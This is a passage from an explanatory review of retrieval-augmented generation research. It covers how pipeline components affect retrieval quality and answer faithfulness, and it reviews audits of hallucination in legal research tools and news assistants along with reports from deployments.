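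Each stage's effect size, η², is the share of the variation in scores associated with that stage. For retrieval, the largest shares were 16% for the embedding model, 14% for the text added to passages and 9% for reranking. For faithfulness, the largest were 22% for rewording the query, 22% for checking and 11% for compression. The choice between dense and hybrid retrieval accounted for less than 4% of the variation in faithfulness.

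Some common additions made answers less faithful. Average faithfulness was 0.645 when the system split the question into parts and 0.778 when it left the question unchanged. Compressing the passages lowered the average from 0.775 to 0.702, probably because it removed supporting text. A method that drafts and verifies several answers averaged 0.811, compared with 0.691 for pipelines with no checking.

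### Is faithfulness unrelated to retrieval quality?

The correlation of −0.01 between NDCG and faithfulness, mentioned earlier, comes from the 113 of these pipelines that had both scores. Pooling the three sets of answer questions doesn't seem to have hidden a relationship, since the correlations within each set (−0.03, −0.05 and +0.10) were all consistent with zero. The paper concludes that the two measures are essentially unrelated and that builders have to test both.

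The advice is sound, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scores come from different questions. NDCG measures how well a pipeline ranked documents for 93 queries on nutrition, finance, science, debate and general knowledge, while faithfulness measures how well its answers to 56 other questions were supported. A pipeline that is good at finding counter-arguments can be no better than others at finding a birthplace. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether better passages for a given question lead to a better-supported answer.

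Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing that. The team took the passages that four finished systems had retrieved for the same 43 questions, then had GPT-5.1 and then Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers from them using the same prompt. For each model, only the passages differed between systems. The table shows those results next to the systems' retrieval scores on the same mix of questions.

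| System | NDCG, top ten | Faithfulness, GPT-5.1 | Faithfulness, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.749 |
| Max-Reliable | 0.804 | 0.687 | 0.771 |
| Balanced | 0.840 | 0.765 | 0.792 |
| Standard | 0.860 | 0.758 | 0.833 |

Here, faithfulness rises with retrieval quality when the questions, prompt and model are the same. The four systems rank in the same order on both measures with Sonnet, and with GPT-5.1 the order differs only for the top two, which are 0.007 apart. Four systems are too few to establish a general relationship, and much of the pattern comes from Speed, which relies on a small embedding model without BM25.

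The table also helps explain why the measured effects of single components are so small. From Speed to Standard, NDCG rises by 0.32 and faithfulness by 0.19 with GPT-5.1 or 0.08 with Sonnet. If faithfulness rose linearly with NDCG, the hybrid's NDCG gain of 0.037 would raise faithfulness by about 0.02 with GPT-5.1 or 0.01 with Sonnet. This estimate is rough because the hybrid's gain comes from different queries, but it is close to the 0.01 gain the team measured. Detecting an effect that small would take thousands of questions.

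Passage quality seemed to matter less with the stronger model. Sonnet's answers were better supported than GPT-5.1's in every system, and the difference was largest with the poor passages from Speed. Both models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may narrow the gap between systems further.

These results do not separate refusals from supported answers, so a system could score higher on faithfulness by declining more often, or lower by attempting harder questions. Mala and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more unsupported answers when search was better, which may partly reflect the difference in how refusals were counted. Their prompt encouraged models to decline, while the short prompt here did not.

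### Do the gains add up?

Adding up the gains reported for each component, as builders often do when choosing them, can overestimate the gain from combining them. In the table of single changes, the three largest retrieval gains came from the reranker, the added opening words and switching off MMR. These gains add up to 0.192, or 47% of the baseline NDCG of 0.412. The Balanced system, which uses all three, scored 0.483, a gain of 17%.

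The researchers attribute the shortfall to overlap between techniques that fix the same rankings. Some overlap is likely, but another of their experiments suggests that it doesn't fully explain the shortfall. If the techniques could replace each other, removing one from the finished system would lower its score only slightly. But removing the reranker from Balanced lowered NDCG by 0.072, removing the opening words lowered it by 0.055, and switching MMR back on lowered it by 0.029. These losses add up to 0.156, more than twice the system's total gain of 0.071. Either something else in Balanced was lowering its score, or the two experiments used different versions of the system, which is possible because the paper lists two under that name.

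For hybrid retrieval and reranking, the most relevant question is whether each is worth less when the other is present. The team estimated this with a difference of differences:

interaction = (y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀)

Here y is the average NDCG, the first digit shows whether reranking was on, and the second shows whether the team had adjusted the balance between BM25 and dense results. A negative value means the two changes together gained less than the sum of their separate gains. On 76 queries the result was −0.110, the strongest overlap in gains among the six pairs tested. On 96 new queries it was +0.027. The researchers concluded that the interaction depends on the queries, so it remains unclear whether a reranker makes careful merging unnecessary.

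Faithfulness gains appear to add up much better, though the evidence is not a direct test. The predicted rise from four separate gains is 0.194, or 28% over a reference score of 0.692. The best pipeline reached 0.911, a rise of 32%, but according to the paper's appendix, it doesn't consist of exactly the four components behind those gains. Luck also probably inflated its score, since it was the highest of more than a hundred noisy scores, and that makes any shortfall harder to see. Hybrid retrieval contributes only 0.018 of the predicted rise, while checking the answer contributes 0.126.

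Before running the experiments, the team had declared a stricter test. It predicted that interactions between pairs of components would explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, measured as

partial η² = SS_interactions / (SS_interactions + SS_residual)

where SS is a sum of squares, the amount of variation assigned to each source. The prediction failed. The full model needed 232 parameters, far more than the 113 pipelines available could determine. An analysis of individual answers put the figure at 4%, and the team later withdrew that estimate because it treated answers from the same pipeline as independent evidence.

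A follow-up experiment tested only rewording and checking, the pair with the strongest apparent interaction. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but explained only 3.3% of the variation. The experiment used 43 questions instead of the planned 200 because access to the model was limited. For faithfulness, the study offers little evidence that components interfere with each other much, but it used too few questions to rule out interactions that would matter for a particular pair.

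### Larger corpora

Many retrieval tests use a few thousand documents, while a company may have hundreds of thousands. As documents are added, the right passage stays just as relevant but has to outrank more passages, some of them distracting. The researchers tested this by expanding their corpus from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents while keeping the questions the same. The faithfulness figures in the table start at 25,000 documents because the 5,000-document figures seem to come from a different set of questions.

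| System | NDCG, 5,000 | NDCG, 200,000 | Faithfulness, 25,000 | Faithfulness, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.415 | 0.245 | 0.575 | 0.463 |
| Standard | 0.510 | 0.432 | 0.767 | 0.793 |
| Balanced | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.850 | 0.838 |
| Max-Reliable | 0.456 | 0.428 | 0.838 | 0.843 |

Standard had the best ranking with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, and Balanced did from 25,000 upwards. At 200,000, Balanced led by 0.059, or 13.7% (p = 0.003). A builder who tested both on a small sample would have chosen the worse one for a large collection, although the gap at 5,000 was only 0.006.

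Speed lost the most. The team suspects that its small embedding model can't tell enough similar documents apart and that BM25 would have helped, but didn't test Speed with BM25. Standard and Balanced both use hybrid retrieval, so we can't tell from the change in their order whether merging becomes more valuable as a corpus grows.

Faithfulness barely changed for the three stronger systems, even where ranking got worse. The researchers suggest that a larger corpus often contains other passages supporting the same answer. They also mention less favorable explanations, such as the model responding to noisier passages with vaguer answers, which are easier to support. Speed's faithfulness fell by 0.11, so a weak search may become riskier as a corpus grows.

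The added documents came from public test collections, and a check of 100 query-document pairs found nine partly relevant and none fully relevant. Real archives contain drafts, superseded versions and near-duplicates, which are harder to tell apart. Each size also used only one selection of documents, so the small p-value doesn't account for the chance that another selection would have produced a different order.

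### Systems that search repeatedly

An agentic system can search again when its first attempt fails, which might make the choice of retriever less important. The corrective loop at the X-ray facility works this way. After the model drafts an answer, the system computes

s = 0.4ρ + 0.3g + 0.3c − 0.05n

where ρ is the relevance of the evidence, g is how well the evidence supports the draft, c is the draft's completeness, and n is the number of names in it that the system can't find in its knowledge graph. If s is below 0.4, it rewrites the query more broadly and searches again, up to two more times. For example, a draft with ρ = 0.5, g = 0.4, c = 0.5 and two unknown names scores 0.37 and triggers another search. The system also searches again if less than half of the evidence holds up or at least three names remain unverified.

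Adding the loop lowered the rate of unsupported claims from 9.4% to 7.9% without the graph and from 11.3% to 8.7% with it. These are among the larger reductions in the study, though neither is statistically reliable. The additional searches may not have caused them, because the system also checks each draft for citations and relevance and can rewrite it once. A rewrite can remove an unsupported claim without new evidence.

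The results in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* are similarly hard to interpret. Sixteen versions of an agentic loop scored between 0.83 and 0.91 for faithfulness with their own answer prompt. When the team regenerated the answers from the same passages with the short prompt, the scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a system without the loop. Much of the loop's apparent advantage therefore came from how it wrote the answer. The loop could also do harm, as when a refinement step discarded 14 of the 15 passages for a question that needed several documents.

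Unlike those two studies, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) swaps the retriever inside an agent. It gives agents hard research questions and a fixed corpus in place of live web search. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever, and it needed fewer searches with the dense retriever. Being able to search again did not make up for the weaker retriever.

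The model mattered even more. Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, answered only 3.9% of questions correctly with BM25. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a stronger agent might reword its queries to recover more of what BM25 misses. The extra correct answers also don't show whether unsupported answers became rarer.

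## Unsupported answers in products people use

Controlled comparisons isolate one component, but they test pipelines that researchers built. Audits of finished products measure how often the tools people use make errors on a given set of questions. They can't show whether hybrid retrieval or a reranker reduced those errors, because most vendors don't disclose how their search works and an auditor can't switch off one part of it. The choice of retriever and model can make a large difference. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares eight legal systems built from two retrievers and four models. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%.

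### Legal research tools in 2024

In 2023, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, released as a preprint in May 2024 and published in 2025. They registered their 202 questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results.

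Of these questions, 80 covered general legal research, including bar exam problems, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 had a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

The researchers read every answer and checked its citations by hand. Another labeller, who hadn't seen the first labels, agreed with 85% of them on a sample of 48 answers (kappa 0.77). The researchers counted both false answers and the misgrounded ones described earlier as hallucinations, and refusals as incomplete.

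| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 17% | 62% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. It searched articles by the company's lawyers, not case law. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

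Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a mistake. If both had the same risk of error per word, answers as long as Westlaw's would raise Lexis+ AI's rate in the last column from 21% to about 31%. Length would then explain less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

Some errors clearly began with the search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. Given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence. Matching the question's words or general meaning wouldn't have been enough, because the system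 first had to identify the legal issue.

The team estimated the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Multiplying that share by a product's hallucination rate gives the percentage of all questions affected by that cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, statute or date) | 6% | 8% | 6% |
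| Reasoning error | 5% | 20% | 8% |

Poor search contributed to errors on a similar share of questions in all three products. Westlaw's higher rate came mainly from reasoning errors, often when it had retrieved relevant documents. Even if fixing the search had prevented every error in the first row, Westlaw would still have hallucinated on about 26% of questions and Lexis+ AI on about 9%. These figures are rough because a hallucinated answer can have several causes, and the researchers could see which documents a product had retrieved but not which parts the model received.

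Errors in the second row would also be hard to fix with better relevance ranking, because an overruled case can match a question as well as the case that replaced it, as with the outdated Wikipedia passages described earlier. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without a citation. The team suspects that the product adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases flagged as bad law, which would hide the source of the claims most likely to be false.

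### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected in a statement on infoDOCKET, a library news site, that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching primary law. The researchers said the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool, Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse. They got access later that month, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools on the same questions.

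Thomson Reuters then said its internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). LexisNexis said its own data suggested a "much lower rate" of hallucination than the Stanford study had found (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024).

The 90% and the 42% could both be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose challenging questions and don't present their rates as typical of lawyers' daily work. Question difficulty matters a great deal, and do Rosario and colleagues found error rates of 2–3% for commercial products on short factual questions. A vendor could support its figure by having outside lawyers label the answers to a random sample of about 1,000 real queries, counting refusals separately, and publishing its definition of an error.

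### Later tests of legal tools

The 2024 rates are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study outdated and criticises people who still cite it against vendors in 2026. Later tests used different questions, products and measures, so we can't use them to measure how far the rates have fallen.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers working without AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had produced them. On the questions they answered, the legal tools were 78–81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources. All four products scored higher overall (74–78%) than the lawyers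 (69%).

These results probably make the industry look better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). None of the market leaders appears in the report. Unsupported answers could also earn partial credit, as when ChatGPT replied on some questions that it couldn't find the judgment or law and then answered from memory.

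Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested a different feature of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, one that surveys the law of all 50 states at once. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw answered yes to 91% of the questions where yes was correct, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI answered yes to only 29% of those questions, and 69% of its yes answers were right.

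In one case Westlaw generated the claim that Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The provisions it cited covered child support and the recovery of food-stamp debts, but none of them allowed that deduction. The search had found text on the right topic, and the model used it as proof. Distracting passages caused errors in the same way in the laboratory.

There are reasons for caution about the accuracy figures. The answer key came from a government survey with many omissions, although only 5 of the 47 disputed Westlaw answers the team checked were right. Westlaw also limits a query to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the context they gave it. The team includes people who built a competing research tool, which scored 83%. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when asked about three states at a time instead of all states at once, so a product's score can depend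 on how someone uses it.

Court records show that lawyers still encounter these errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Afane and colleagues note that most such cases have involved general chatbots, but some involve legal products. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In April, another court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. These counts can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used the same tools without trouble. The growth in cases may just reflect wider use.

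A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool gave a plausible answer and cited a real case, but the case did not support the answer.

### AI assistants and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the largest study of news answers. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

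The four assistants differed much more in sourcing than in accuracy. Between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers had significant accuracy problems.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Any significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

Sourcing problems averaged 31%, or about 18% without Gemini. This category comes close to measuring unsupported answers, because the journalists judged whether the cited source supported the answer's claims. But it also includes answers that cite nothing, which raised Gemini's rate considerably because 42% of its answers had no direct link. An answer without links may still be supported by what the search retrieved, but the reader has no way to check.

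The prompts probably made Gemini look worse. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, and Gemini's answers often credited the broadcaster without linking to any of its material. For example, an answer to Canada's CBC said that "CBC News reports" had connected the Los Angeles fires to climate change, but the link went to the American broadcaster NPR. The claim about the fires may well be true, even though the attribution was wrong. Someone who asks a question without naming a broadcaster might see fewer of these errors.

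Some of the factual errors occurred because the search returned old material. Copilot used a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Others occurred because the model misstated a sound source. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Better search could help with the first error but not with the second.

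The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in a smaller BBC study of answers from December 2024. When assistants refuse so rarely, missing or outdated evidence is likely to lead to wrong or unsupported answers.

Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, which is too large a drop to be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. However, the comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. The models, such as GPT-4o in ChatGPT, are also out of date by now. In its press release, EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

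### Reports from deployments

An organisation that runs its own system can change one part of the search and measure the difference, which an outside auditor can't do. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, did this at the computer maker Dell, using a pipeline modelled on a production system for technical support. The pipeline already combined BM25 with a dense retriever and reranked the results. They tested adding a step in which a language model rewords the question, the system searches again, and RRF merges the two reranked lists. The study therefore measures the effect of merging results from two wordings of a question, not from two retrievers.

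They conclude that reranking and truncating the list largely cancelled the benefit of the second search. On 115 questions a model wrote from support articles, the share with the right article in the top ten fell from 50–51% to 44–48%. RRF can cause such a drop. With most rewordings, the two lists of ten shared only about one passage, so the merged top ten held roughly the best five from each. If the original search had ranked the right article between sixth and tenth, merging would usually push it out of the top ten.

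But the system passes only the top three passages to the model. Plain merging raised the share of questions with the right article in those three from about 37% to between 38% and 41%, a gain of one to five questions out of 115. The gain isn't statistically significant, so the evidence is consistent with either a small benefit or none. Average retrieval time rose from 55 to 66 seconds. The team didn't score the answers, so we don't know whether unsupported ones became rarer.

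Laysa Uchoa of the consultancy NordCloud described a much larger effect at OpenSearch's 2026 European conference. According to OpenSearch's summary of the talk, hallucination rates in production systems fell by more than 80% after teams moved from vector search to hybrid retrieval. Those teams also changed how they split documents and evaluated the system, so hybrid retrieval may account for only part of the drop. The summary gives no starting rate, number of questions or definition of a hallucination. A fall from 40% to 8% and a fall from 5% to 1% are both 80% reductions, and a system could achieve either by declining to answer more questions.

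Testing the claim would require running the same real questions with and without hybrid retrieval, with everything else unchanged. People who don't know which version wrote an answer would label it as correct, unsupported or abstained. If the true rate of unsupported answers fell from 10% to 2%, about 140 questions per version would usually be enough to detect the drop. Detecting the small differences in the controlled comparisons would take far more questions.
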